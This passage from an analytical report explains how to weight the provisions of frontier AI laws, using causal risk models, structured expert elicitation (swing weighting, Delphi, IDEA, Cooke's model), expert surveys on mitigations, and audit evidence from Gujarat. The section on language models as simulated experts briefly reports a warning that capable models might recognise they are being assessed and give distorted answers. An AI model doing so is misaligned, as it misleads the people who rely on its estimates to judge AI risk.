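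A model can also omit a route to harm. Fault trees can include a "leak" term for causes missing from the tree, but Murray and colleagues set it to zero for simplicity and acknowledge that they haven't covered every path. Jackson and colleagues note that many current methods may therefore give only a lower bound on risk. They argue that a lower bound can be enough to compare interventions, but not to show that a system is safe.

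That is true for weights only if the missing routes do not change the balance between provisions. In the third row, criminals have a 2% chance each year of obtaining a dangerous model from a developer outside the law, where neither the testing duty nor the security duty applies and only the response can stop them. This raises the reporting duty's share from 14% to 25%. A constant leak term would not have captured this change, because it adds harm without specifying which provision reduces it. The nuclear advisers were similarly concerned that a reactor model will distort the importance of its components if it treats fires or human error incompletely.

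Routes can also appear after the law takes effect. Most risk models describe a fixed attack against a fixed defence, but real attackers change tactics when one route closes. If half the criminals stopped by a testing duty switch to another AI model, the duty's swing is about half what a static calculation gives.

### From a legal duty to a working safeguard

The largest change in the table comes from the gap between what a law requires and what companies do. In the original example, the testing duty lowers the miss rate from 0.8 to 0.5. The size of that drop depends on whether the law covers the developer, whether the developer obeys, whether its tests are good, and whether it acts on the results.

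Suppose that thorough testing, with prompt action on the findings, would miss only 20% of dangerous capabilities. A miss rate of 0.5 then means that the duty brings half of all developers up to this standard. If the duty brings only one in five up to the standard, the miss rate is 0.68. As the last row shows, testing then drops from the most valuable of the three duties to the least, although neither the wording of the law nor the technical merits of testing have changed.

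The pessimistic figure is plausible because Casper, Singh and colleagues found few specific public responses to outside evaluators' findings. The laws also give companies considerable discretion in how they comply. Jackson and colleagues observe that the EU AI Act and SB 53 call for risk assessments but largely leave the methods undefined, so a company might comply with a rigorous assessment or a superficial one.

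A duty to follow a published safety framework has the same difficulty. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* found that many companies' thresholds for dangerous cyber capabilities rely on undefined terms such as "meaningful" and "significant", and often don't specify whether the attacker using the model is a novice or an expert. A company could follow such a framework faithfully and still decide that its new model falls below the threshold. The analyst then has to estimate how often the law would change that decision, which depends more on the company's incentives than on its technology.

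These estimates are hard to check against results because the catastrophes they cover have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. For example, an experiment that gives novice hackers access to an AI system can measure how much the system helps them. Jackson and colleagues also recommend building several models on different assumptions, since two models that give different estimates of yearly damage may still rank interventions in the same order.

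Weights depend on relative effects, so agreement of this kind helps in setting them, but only if the models differ in the assumption that matters to the ranking. Several models could differ on attackers, benchmarks and damage and still all wrongly rank the testing duty first, because they all assume that companies obey it in substance. An experiment with novice hackers wouldn't reveal the mistake, because it measures what the AI can do, not how developers respond to a law.

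## Drawing weights from experts

Nobody has tested experimentally how frontier developers respond to an audit mandate, so many of the numbers in a causal model must come from expert judgement. Even experts give poor estimates when questions are put to them carelessly. Four procedures can reduce these errors. Swing weighting produces relative weights directly, while the Delphi method, the IDEA protocol and Cooke's classical model produce estimates of harm from which an analyst can calculate weights.

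### Swing weighting

In swing weighting, experts compare the losses from different deletions.

1. The analyst gives each expert the full text of the law and a list of its provisions, and explains what deleting each one would mean.
2. The expert picks the provision whose deletion would increase expected harm the most and gives it 100 points.
3. The expert scores the others against it, so a provision whose deletion would do half as much damage gets 50.
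4. The analyst tests the scores by asking about combinations of provisions.
5. The analyst divides each score by the total.

Suppose an expert gives an audit duty 100 points, incident reporting 60 and whistleblower protection 40. The weights are then 50%, 30% and 20%. These scores imply that losing both reporting and whistleblower protection would be as bad as losing the audit, and the analyst should ask whether the expert believes that. If the expert thinks losing both would be worse, either the scores are wrong or the two provisions are partial substitutes. If they are partial substitutes, no set of separate weights will be accurate.

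The scores are only relative, so an expert who thinks the law would save thousands of lives and another who thinks it nearly useless could give the same weights.

### Delphi and IDEA

In the Delphi method, experts privately answer the same questions and give their reasons. A facilitator sends everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and the experts answer again. This repeats until the answers settle or the group completes a preset number of rounds. For a legal provision, the result is a range of estimates of its effect, with the arguments for the high and low ones.

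*The Delphi technique in ecology and biological conservation* (2015), a review, names reduced social pressure as a major strength of the method. This could matter a great deal for AI laws, because an employee who thinks their company ignores its own safety framework can say so without contradicting a manager in public. But experts may move towards the middle of the group simply because it is the middle, so the analyst should keep the first-round answers as well as the last.

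The IDEA protocol adds a discussion to the Delphi rounds. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, describe its four stages:

1. Investigate: each expert studies the questions and privately makes a first estimate.
2. Discuss: the experts see how their estimates compare, question each other's evidence and clear up different readings of the questions. They don't have to agree.
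3. Estimate: each expert privately makes a second estimate.
4. Aggregate: the analyst combines the second estimates mathematically.

To estimate a quantity, the expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess, then says how likely the true value is to fall within that range. Asking for the extremes first discourages experts from settling on a best guess and then adding a little on each side. For the probability of a single event, the protocol leaves out the last step because people find it confusing to say how confident they are in a probability.

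Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested IDEA on 14 questions about the future of the Great Barrier Reef. Neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted which of the 76 participants would be accurate. Most of the eight randomly formed groups did at least as well as the median individual. But the groups were as overconfident as their members. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so only 69% of the time in the first round.

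The discussion also helped participants catch mistakes. One corrected an estimate of a starfish species' density from 60 per survey tow to 0.6, which was closer to the true figure of 0.14. An expert on AI law could make a similar error by assuming that an audit clause requires tests of the model when it requires only a check of the paperwork.

### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know but the experts do not. An expert usually answers each question with a 5th percentile, a median and a 95th percentile. These divide the possible answers into four bins, and the truth should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

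The calibration score measures how well the expert's results fit those percentages. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. With N seed questions, let pₖ be the expected share of true answers in bin k and sₖ the actual share. Then

T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

The calibration score is the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds T. It is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by bad luck.

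The information score rewards narrow ranges. The analyst sets a background range for each question, slightly wider than the span of all the experts' answers and the truth. If rₖ is the share of that range that bin k covers, then

information = average over the questions of Σ pₖ ln(pₖ / rₖ)

An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores. Experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst sets the cutoff where the combined forecast scores best on the seed questions.

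In an invented example with ten seed questions, a cautious expert gives wide ranges and an overconfident one gives narrow ranges:

| | Cautious expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in each bin | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
| Calibration score | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Typical percentiles, on a background range of 0 to 100 | 20, 50, 80 | 40, 50, 60 |
| Information score | 0.23 | 1.15 |
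| Share of the weight, before any cutoff | 99% | 1% |

The overconfident expert's answers are five times as informative, but this barely raises that expert's weight, because calibration scores vary far more than information scores. The model produces a probability distribution for a legal provision's effect, drawn mostly from the experts who have shown that they can judge their own uncertainty.

Such experts are scarce. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, reviewed 49 studies with 530 experts, and about three-quarters of the experts failed the calibration test at the 5% level. Luck alone does not explain the differences between experts. If it did, randomly swapping answers among a panel's members would have left the panel's scores much the same. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score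 was higher than those of 95% of the shuffled panels, while luck would have produced two or three such studies.

Researchers can rarely check the model against the quantities it was meant to estimate, so they test it on seed questions they held back. With ten questions, they calculate the weights from eight, score the combined forecast on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 ways of dividing the set. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. Forecasts using Cooke's weights were slightly less well calibrated on average (0.43 against 0.54) but considerably more informative. The advantage was much smaller in panels whose best expert was poorly calibrated.

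Earlier tests of Cooke's weights gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Robert Clemen found an advantage in nine of 14 studies, which was not statistically significant. They also report that Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in one analysis but not in a larger one. Clemen, Lin and Cheng held back one question at a time. Colson and Cooke argue that this biases the test against Cooke's weights, because removing a question raises the weight of experts who answered it badly.

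*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out another problem, which is that an older comparison, in which Cooke's weights won 44 times out of 45, judged the forecasts by the same formula that set the weights. Holding questions back doesn't fully solve this, because the formula stays the same. But Colson and Cooke also cite a test with a different measure, in which the median from Cooke's weights was closer to the truth than the equal-weight median in 74% of held-back predictions. The evidence for the model is therefore fairly good where suitable seed questions exist.

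### A question about an audit clause

All of these procedures depend on the wording of the questions. Here is one for an audit clause in an invented federal law:

> A federal law takes effect on 1 January 2028 and replaces all state laws on frontier AI. It contains every duty in California's SB 53 and adds an audit clause. Each year an outside auditor with full access to a company's models and safety records must report to the regulator whether the company has followed its published safety framework. The law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The regulator investigates every breach that an auditor reports and fines the company $1 million for each one it confirms. Imagine 1,000 ways in which the years 2028 to 2030 could unfold under this law. In how many does an AI model from any developer contribute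 materially to a cyberattack that causes more than $1 billion in damage? Now delete the audit clause and change nothing else in the law. Companies may still hire auditors voluntarily. In how many does such an attack occur? For each answer, give the lowest plausible number, the highest plausible number and your best guess.

The question specifies the law's other provisions, the enforcement, the harm, the period and the developers covered. It counts attacks that use any developer's model because criminals stopped by the law might switch to a model it doesn't cover. It doesn't specify how many companies would hire auditors voluntarily because the expert needs to judge that.

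"How important are audits?" fixes none of this. Two experts could both answer "very important" although their estimates of the swing differed a hundredfold.

If the best guesses are 50 attacks with the clause and 56 without, the swing is six attacks in 1,000 futures, or 0.6 percentage points over three years. Suppose the expert also gives ranges of 20 to 100 with the clause and 22 to 110 without. The expert may be unsure only about how dangerous the period will be, and fairly confident that audits would prevent about a tenth of attacks. Subtracting the extremes would hide that confidence, because it would suggest that the clause could do anything from causing 78 attacks to preventing 90. In *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026) note a related problem in medical trials, which is that experts who estimate outcomes with and without a treatment tend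 to base one answer on the other, so analysts shouldn't treat the two as independent. Analysts should therefore ask a third question, about the difference itself.

Such detailed questions take time, and Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend no more than 15 to 20 in a day of face-to-face work. Ten provisions with three types of harm would need 30. A faster design uses the full question for one provision and swing weighting for the rest. If the audit clause has 100 points and prevents six attacks, a reporting duty with 60 points prevents about 3.6.

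### Finding seed questions for rare catastrophes

Cooke's model is hard to apply to AI laws because there are no past AI catastrophes on which to base seed questions, and even a future catastrophe would not show how much risk a provision would have reduced.

Rare events also provide little evidence about which experts are good judges of risk. Suppose one expert puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% in each of a series of independent cases and another puts it at 5%. Each case that passes without a catastrophe favours the first expert by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. It would take 73 such cases to favour the first expert by 20 to one.

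Near-term forecasting questions are one substitute. An analyst could ask how many incident reports California will receive in the first half of 2027, or how many developers will have changed their safety frameworks six months after New York's law takes effect. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) is a precedent. It used past changes in food prices as seed questions to score experts, then asked them about prices under different hypothetical forms of Brexit.

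For an AI law, such questions can test whether an expert understands how companies behave with and without a legal duty, but not whether the expert knows how much harm a precaution prevents once a company takes it. An expert could predict every company's compliance correctly and still be badly wrong about how much harm audits prevent.

Near-term AI questions also tend to have related answers, because one federal decision or one unexpectedly capable model could move most of them in the same direction. A well-calibrated expert who missed that event would look badly calibrated. In Calleo's simulations, a test that should have rejected 5% of perfectly calibrated experts rejected up to 68% of them when the questions were related. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them can provide more information than about 15 independent questions. Questions about different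 companies, countries and kinds of behaviour would help more than a long list about the same few laboratories.

Questions about other regulated industries are closer to the AI question because they can also ask for the effect of a rule. An analyst might ask how much a particular inspection programme reduced injuries, then check the answers against a study the experts have not read. However, an AI researcher may know nothing about factory inspections, and a high score might show only that the researcher gives sensibly wide ranges when ignorant. The study's result is also an estimate. If it ranges from 5% to 35%, the analyst can't be sure which of the expert's bins contains the true reduction.

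Using both types of question would at least show whether the same experts do well on each. If they don't, there is little reason to think that either score predicts how well an expert judges AI catastrophes, and equal weights are safer. The number of questions also matters. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that ten questions are too few to establish whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgments.

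### Language models as simulated experts

Language models can answer hundreds of questions cheaply, which is why Murray and colleagues used them for most of their cyberattack scenarios. At the workshop that Jackson and colleagues report on, some participants objected that nobody had shown the models' estimates to be accurate, while others pointed out that very few humans know both AI and a field such as biosecurity well. Studies have found that simulated experts do better on well-documented subjects and that different models disagree. Frontier AI laws are new, so models have had little documentation of their effects to learn from.

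Using AI systems to estimate the risks of AI systems is also circular. Jackson and colleagues warn that more capable models might recognise that they are taking part in an assessment and give distorted answers. The company that trained the model simulating the experts may also have to obey the provision being weighted, which creates a conflict of interest. Five personas run on one model share its mistakes, so they are not equivalent to five independent experts.

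None of this rules out language models. An analyst can score them on the same seed questions as the humans, provided the answers became known only after the models' training ended. The models may also be useful for work that needs less judgement. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) wrote down their reasons before giving scores in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, a pilot study of government responses to AI emergencies. They suggest that in a larger study human experts could argue each case in words and a language model could convert the arguments into ratings, so that everyone uses the scale the same way. Language models could also answer a draft questionnaire before the experts see it, which might expose ambiguous wording.

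### Choosing the panel and combining its answers

Almost everyone who knows frontier AI well has some stake in how governments regulate it. Company staff know best what their employers would do without a law, but their employers gain if costly provisions look useless. Advocates may have spent years campaigning for a particular clause. Academics may have fewer direct interests, though some take company funding and many have never seen a safety team at work.

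The mix of experts on a panel can change the average weight even if no expert changes their answer. Suppose every industry expert gives an audit clause a weight of 10%, every academic 25% and every advocate 40%. A panel of ten industry experts, five academics and five advocates averages 21%. A panel of five industry experts, five academics and ten advocates averages 29%. Analysts should therefore publish each group's answers separately.

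Relying on volunteers can also skew a panel, because people with strong opinions may be more likely to take part. Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing experts at random where possible and recording why any decline. An analyst could also divide the questions by expertise, asking compliance staff what companies would do and security researchers how much harm those actions would prevent.

Averaging experts' weights can produce an answer that none of them believes. If one expert gives a clause 80% of a law's weight and another gives it 20%, the first thinks that 20% of the law's effect survives when the legislature deletes the clause, and the second thinks that 80% does. Reporting the average, 50%, hides the disagreement that a legislator most needs to know about.

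Averaging ranges is even riskier. In an example from Cooke and colleagues, one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11. Averaging the endpoints gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their full probability distributions instead keeps both original ranges plausible. Cooke (2026) adds in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* that experts' errors in single-number forecasts appear to include so many extreme values that an average may never stabilize, however many experts contribute.

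The result can also depend on whether the analyst averages swings or weights. Suppose one expert thinks audits would prevent ten units of harm and reporting five, while another thinks audits would prevent 0.1 and reporting 0.9. Averaging the swings first gives audits 63% of the weight. Converting each expert's swings to weights first gives audits 38%. Averaging swings is right for someone who accepts both experts' estimates of the scale of harm, but it lets the more alarmed expert decide the ranking. When the two methods give different results, the analyst should report both.

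### Comparing whole bills

Experts may find it easier to compare two bills than to put a number on one clause. In a discrete-choice design, each expert sees a series of pairs. One bill might have an annual audit and a 15-day reporting deadline, and the other a 72-hour deadline and whistleblower protection but no audit. The expert says which would leave less expected harm. The analyst then looks for the provision values that best explain the choices, usually with a logistic model:

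P(expert chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

Here V is the sum of the values of a bill's provisions. If an audit has a value of 1.2 and fast reporting 0.8, a bill with only the audit should beat a bill with only fast reporting 60% of the time. The analyst can add terms for combinations, such as an audit with large fines, to test whether the provisions are worth more together than separately. But ten provisions allow 1,024 bills and 45 pairs of provisions, so a small panel can test only a few combinations.

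Simple comparisons also suit small panels. Mengesha and colleagues chose coarse ratings because, with so few raters, they considered a reliable ordering more useful than precise but noisy numbers.

The main weakness of the design is that agreement among experts can inflate the estimated difference between two provisions. If all 20 experts prefer a 72-hour deadline to a 15-day one, the model assigns the difference a very large value, even if each expert thinks it trivial. The analyst can limit this by making experts give up something to get the faster deadline, such as a yearly audit or a higher fine. The analyst can also include some pairs in which the shorter bill contains the stronger duties, since an expert who always picks the longer bill may be judging by length alone.

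## What expert surveys say about AI provisions

Several groups of researchers have surveyed experts about measures to reduce AI risk, but none set out to produce weights. In the most detailed survey, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024) asked 76 experts about 27 individual measures that developers of the largest models could take. Many of these measures resemble provisions in AI laws. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is newer and surveyed more experts (272), but they judged "pragmatic mitigations" as a package, so their answers don't distinguish one provision from another.

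### Ratings of individual measures

The 76 experts specialised in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, discrimination, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks. They said how much they agreed that each measure would effectively reduce four kinds of risk, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". They could also answer "I don't know" or "not feasible".

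Uuk and colleagues recommend prioritizing eight of the measures, because experts rated them well on all four risks and often included them when choosing the best combination of ten. The table shows the percentage of experts who somewhat or strongly agreed that each of the eight would work.

| Measure | Critical sectors | Democratic processes | CBRN | Bias and discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
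| Incident reporting and sharing of security information | 91 | 72 | 91 | 70 |
| Pre-deployment risk assessment | 82 | 70 | 86 | 78 |
| Third-party audits of models before deployment | 79 | 62 | 87 | 79 |
| Outside assessment of the company's testing | 79 | 63 | 83 | 74 |
| Whistleblower protection | 72 | 66 | 75 | 70 |
| Risk-focused governance, such as a board risk committee | 74 | 59 | 79 | 63 |
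| Filtering of a model's inputs and outputs | 68 | 51 | 84 | 66 |
| Risk thresholds that trigger a halt | 72 | 51 | 78 | 54 |

Agreement ranges from 70% to 91% for incident reporting, 70% to 86% for risk assessment, 62% to 87% for audits and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection. All eight measures scored highest on CBRN risks, though incident reporting scored equally high on critical sectors. Only 12 of the 76 experts specialised in CBRN, but everyone rated every risk. The percentages are shares of all 76 experts, so an "I don't know" lowers a measure's score as much as a disagreement does.

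The choice of these eight depends partly on risks that the American frontier laws do not target. Restrictions on a model's risky capabilities, such as acting autonomously over long periods, scored 72% on critical sectors and 75% on CBRN, the same as whistleblower protection. But they scored only 33% on bias, which probably kept them off the list. A measure missing from the table may therefore still deserve weight in an analysis of SB 53, which concerns catastrophes.

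The sample also has problems. Uuk and colleagues invited 303 experts, of whom 76 took part and another 29 started the survey but didn't finish. Only six of the 76 worked in industry. The lead author works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, and the authors acknowledge that the people who replied may worry about AI more than those who didn't. Even in a random sample of this size, a score of 75% would have a margin of error of about ten points either way, so some of the order in the table could be due to chance.

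### Turning agreement into weights

The simplest way to get weights from these ratings is to divide the midpoint of each measure's range by the sum of all eight midpoints. The next table shows these weights and two other sets from the same survey, one based on how often experts put a measure in their best ten and the other on how many strongly agreed that it would reduce CBRN risks.

| Measure | Midpoint of agreement | Weight from midpoint | Weight from best-ten choices | Weight from strong agreement on CBRN |
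|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 80.5% | 13.9% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| Risk assessment | 78.0% | 13.5% | 13.0% | 12.7% |
| Third-party audits | 74.5% | 12.9% | 15.7% | 11.6% |
| Outside assessment of testing | 73.0% | 12.6% | 11.1% | 10.9% |
| Whistleblower protection | 70.5% | 12.2% | 13.3% | 13.7% |
| Risk-focused governance | 69.0% | 11.9% | 12.0% | 9.9% |
| Filtering | 67.5% | 11.7% | 10.3% | 12.3% |
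| Risk thresholds | 64.5% | 11.2% | 11.1% | 13.4% |

The weights from the midpoints range only from about 11% to 14%, so using them gives nearly the same result as counting clauses. If a legislature deleted two of the eight measures from a law, retention would be 75% by clause count and between 73% and 77% by weight, whichever two it deleted.

The weights in the other two columns are slightly more spread out, but every weight still falls between 9% and 16%. The ranking changes more between columns than the range does. Third-party audits rank first when experts choose their best ten, third on the midpoints and sixth on strong agreement about CBRN risks. Whistleblower protection has the lowest total agreement of the eight on CBRN but the second-highest strong agreement.

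The survey doesn't show whether a few provisions account for most of a law's value, because this way of calculating weights could never have produced a dominant provision. Uuk and colleagues recommended only measures that more than half of the experts thought effective. Suppose every expert agreed that one measure works and only half agreed about each of the other seven. The first measure's weight would be 100 / (100 + 7 × 50), or 22%, even if every expert believed it would provide nine-tenths of the total risk reduction.

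### Why agreement is not an effect size

Experts' agreement that a measure would effectively reduce risk doesn't show how much they think it would reduce it. Suppose 90% of experts think a reporting duty would prevent 2% of expected harm, and 60% think a power to block releases would prevent 30%. In each case, the remaining experts think the measure would prevent none. More experts think the reporting duty would help, but the average estimate of harm prevented is 1.8% for the reporting duty and 18% for the power to block releases. The power to block releases should therefore have ten times the weight.

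An analyst also cannot infer effects from agreement without knowing how much the experts' estimates vary. Suppose experts agree whenever they think a measure prevents more than some minimum amount of harm, and their estimates form a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. On CBRN risks, 91% agreement about incident reporting would put that minimum 1.34 standard deviations below the median estimate. For whistleblower protection, at 75%, it would be 0.67 below. These same percentages would mean that the median expert thinks incident reporting prevents about 1.6 times as much harm as whistleblower protection if one standard deviation is a factor of two, but more than four times as much if it is a factor of ten.

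An earlier survey by the same team suggests that the wording matters. In June 2024, 15 people at an AI safety conference rated how effective each of 37 measures was likely to be over the next five years. Risk thresholds that trigger a halt came first, and incident reporting was not in the top five. In the main survey, thresholds had the lowest midpoint of the eight priorities and incident reporting had the highest. This is weak evidence, because the earlier survey had so few respondents and the two groups were different. But it is what one would expect if experts disagree about thresholds and those who support them think they would be very effective.

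### The assumption of good execution

Uuk and colleagues told respondents to imagine that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well and that a competent regulator supervised them. In the formula for a provision's swing, m(q − p), this instruction sets q, the share of the benefit achieved with the law, close to 1. It doesn't specify p, the share achieved without the law, so respondents had to imagine it themselves. The answers are therefore mostly about m, the harm that the precaution itself can prevent.

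For a real statute, q could be far below 1 and could vary a lot between provisions. Two measures with identical ratings would have very different swings if companies carried out one thoroughly and treated the other as paperwork. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that the survey may have overestimated the practical effect of some measures, and several of their participants complained that a lot depended on these "ifs". Uuk and colleagues also observe that the best-rated measures overlap with what leading companies had already promised. That raises p, so a measure could deserve its high rating and still add little as a legal duty.

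Good execution also includes good drafting, which a legislature changes when it weakens a bill. The survey described a third-party audit as an independent safety assessment of a model before deployment, by auditors with appropriate access. Illinois's annual audit checks whether the developer followed its own framework, so the survey's score for audits is a rating of a different provision. One participant in the earlier survey thought that audits are powerful only if someone has defined acceptable risk and models that fail cannot be deployed. Several experts also warned that the value of a pre-deployment risk assessment depends on who carries it out, since a company that wants to release a model has a reason to find it safe.

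Another group of experts thought execution mattered more than anything in the law's text. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European policymakers, academics and others in mid-2024. They used a policy Delphi, a version of the method designed to bring out disagreements instead of settling them. Asked to rate what would keep the EU's AI rules useful as the technology changed, 84% called it important to give the European AI Office and national authorities enough resources for enforcement, compared with 61% for a technology-neutral definition of AI and 50% for regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. The instruction to assume a competent regulator thus held constant the factor this panel rated highest.

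### Why RAND's panel ranked audits near the bottom

A more recent American survey appears to contradict the high ratings for audits. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study by the research institute RAND. In three rounds in January and February 2025, 24 US-based experts assessed 11 categories of legal and policy measures for reducing the chance of an AI catastrophe. The panel rated mandatory audits, mandatory safety standards and government restrictions on particular actors among the least promising categories. It rated incentives to find and disclose risks, and voluntary safety standards, as the most promising. The panel had doubts about most of the categories and became more sceptical about their feasibility as the rounds went on.

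Uuk and colleagues asked whether a measure would work if a legislature had enacted it and companies and regulators carried it out properly. RAND's panel instead judged whether the measures were desirable and feasible, and thought comprehensive federal action unlikely in the next five to ten years. The same expert could say without contradiction that a good audit would prevent a lot of harm and that the United States was unlikely to get one.

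Suppose a well-run audit mandate would prevent ten units of harm and has a 10% chance of becoming law, while a disclosure programme would prevent three units and has a 60% chance. For an advocate choosing which to campaign for, the audit mandate has an expected value of 1.0 units and the disclosure programme 1.8. But if a bill contains both and a committee deletes the audit mandate, the bill would prevent ten fewer units of harm. RAND's ranking is therefore not a reason to give less weight to an audit clause that was already in the draft.

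Feasibility can also mean whether a measure can be carried out properly once it passes, and that should count toward its weight. An audit clause will prevent less harm if there are too few qualified auditors or no agreed way to test for a danger. Uuk and colleagues counted a measure as infeasible only if the science was too immature to carry it out properly, and at least 91% of their experts thought each measure feasible in that sense. A judgement that mixes this kind of feasibility with the chance of enactment can't be converted into a weight, because only the first should count.

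Romanosky and colleagues' panel may also have thought that audits would work badly. ThinkTankWeekly's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (2026), a summary on a site that digests think-tank reports, gives the measures average effectiveness scores of 3.3 for developers, 3.0 for users without bad intentions and 2.3 for malicious users. It doesn't explain the scale, and it gives the number of experts as 16 where Romanosky and colleagues give 24, so the scores may not be reliable. They are also averages across the measures, so they don't show how the panel rated audits in particular. If they are right, the panel thought the measures would be less effective against malicious users, who cause several of the harms that the state laws target.

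Disclosure measures rated highly in both studies. Incident reporting had the highest midpoint in one, and incentives to disclose risks were one of the two best categories in the other. The studies differ on whether the law should compel disclosure. The choice of experts may explain some of that difference, since all of RAND's were based in the United States and fewer than half of the other group lived there.

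Judgements about feasibility can also go out of date quickly. Illinois has since passed an audit mandate, although a procedural one, and Congress is considering bills that would go further. Neither event has much effect on how much harm a good audit would prevent.

Ojanen and colleagues asked the European panel separately how desirable and how likely each policy was, and the answers could differ widely. Among respondents, 86% thought robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only about 27% thought it likely. Nearly half wanted severe safety restrictions on ever more capable models, while 82% thought these unlikely or were neutral. If the survey had asked only how promising each policy was, an expert who wanted a policy but expected it to fail might have given the same middling answer as one who was indifferent to it.

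Asking separately also helps to explain a disagreement about voluntary rules. In the European survey, 80% disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards and codes of practice, whereas RAND's panel put voluntary standards near the top. The Europeans were saying what the EU should do, while the Americans were considering what might be achievable. However, the European panel included only two people from industry in its first round and one in its second, which Ojanen and colleagues warn may have increased the panel's faith in formal regulation.

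### A survey that could produce weights

A survey designed to produce weights would name a particular harm and period and ask what would happen if a legislature deleted one provision, as the sample question about an audit clause does. Some of Uuk and colleagues' participants asked for this kind of detail, such as whether the threat was a state developing a new pathogen or a criminal modifying a model.

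For each provision, respondents would estimate m, q and p instead of rating their agreement. The chance that the provision passes would be a separate question, if the survey included it at all.

The table below uses invented answers for four of the provisions. The last column shows the weights recalculated from the agreement midpoints for these four alone.

| Provision | Harm prevented if done properly (units) | Share achieved with the provision | Share achieved without it | Swing (units) | Weight from swing | Weight from agreement |
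|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 8 | 90% | 50% | 3.2 | 33% | 27% |
| Risk assessment | 10 | 90% | 80% | 1.0 | 10% | 26% |
| Third-party audits | 10 | 60% | 40% | 2.0 | 20% | 25% |
| Whistleblower protection | 6 | 80% | 20% | 3.6 | 37% | 23% |

In this example, whistleblower protection has the lowest agreement and the smallest potential benefit, but the largest swing, because companies would provide little of it voluntarily. Risk assessment falls to 10% because most companies would do it anyway. Experts could give these answers without changing their answers to the original survey.

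Asking for numbers also avoids a problem with rankings. In the first round of the European survey, respondents had difficulty ranking policies and said many were equally important, so Ojanen and colleagues dropped the rankings from the second round. An expert can use numbers to show that two provisions are equal or that one is worth ten times the other, whereas a ranking would look the same in both cases.

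The survey should also ask about deleting pairs of provisions that seem likely to overlap, such as third-party audits and outside assessments of a company's testing, which might both catch the same mistake. Uuk and colleagues asked for combinations of ten measures, and access for outside researchers ranked lower there than when experts rated it alone. Audits and similar measures may already serve some of the same purpose, but Uuk and colleagues caution that respondents to such a complex survey may simply have been inconsistent.

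Length would limit such a survey. The original survey required 108 ratings, one for each pairing of measure and risk, which may help explain why 29 people abandoned it. Covering eight provisions and a single harm would require 24 estimates, slightly more than the 15 to 20 that Hemming, Burgman and colleagues recommend in a day. The organisers could divide the estimates by expertise, so that technical experts would estimate only how much harm each of the eight provisions would prevent.

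The technical experts would have the harder job. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says researchers are still assessing how well risk management for general-purpose AI works, and advises policymakers to look for more evidence from real-world applications. Until more evidence is available, the experts will have to base many of their estimates on what similar duties have achieved in other industries.

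## Evidence from other industries on audits, inspections and incident reporting

Researchers have measured how audits affect pollution, how inspections affect workplace injuries and how incident reporting affects hospital patients. The most useful studies examine what happens when one rule changes and the rest of the law stays in place, which is close to the definition of a swing.

### Who picks and pays the auditor

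The clearest result on audits comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly environmental audit. As in most audit markets, the plants chose and paid their own auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, ran a two-year experiment with the state's pollution regulator. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups and left the old system in place for one of them. For the other group, they made four changes:

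- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. It averaged 45,000 rupees, against a market price of about 24,000, which was too little to cover the cost of an honest audit.
- Independent technical staff repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat readings.

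Under the old system, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For one air pollutant, they reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, when 59% actually did. The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Audit firms that worked under both systems reported more honestly under the new rules, so the improvement wasn't simply due to better auditors.

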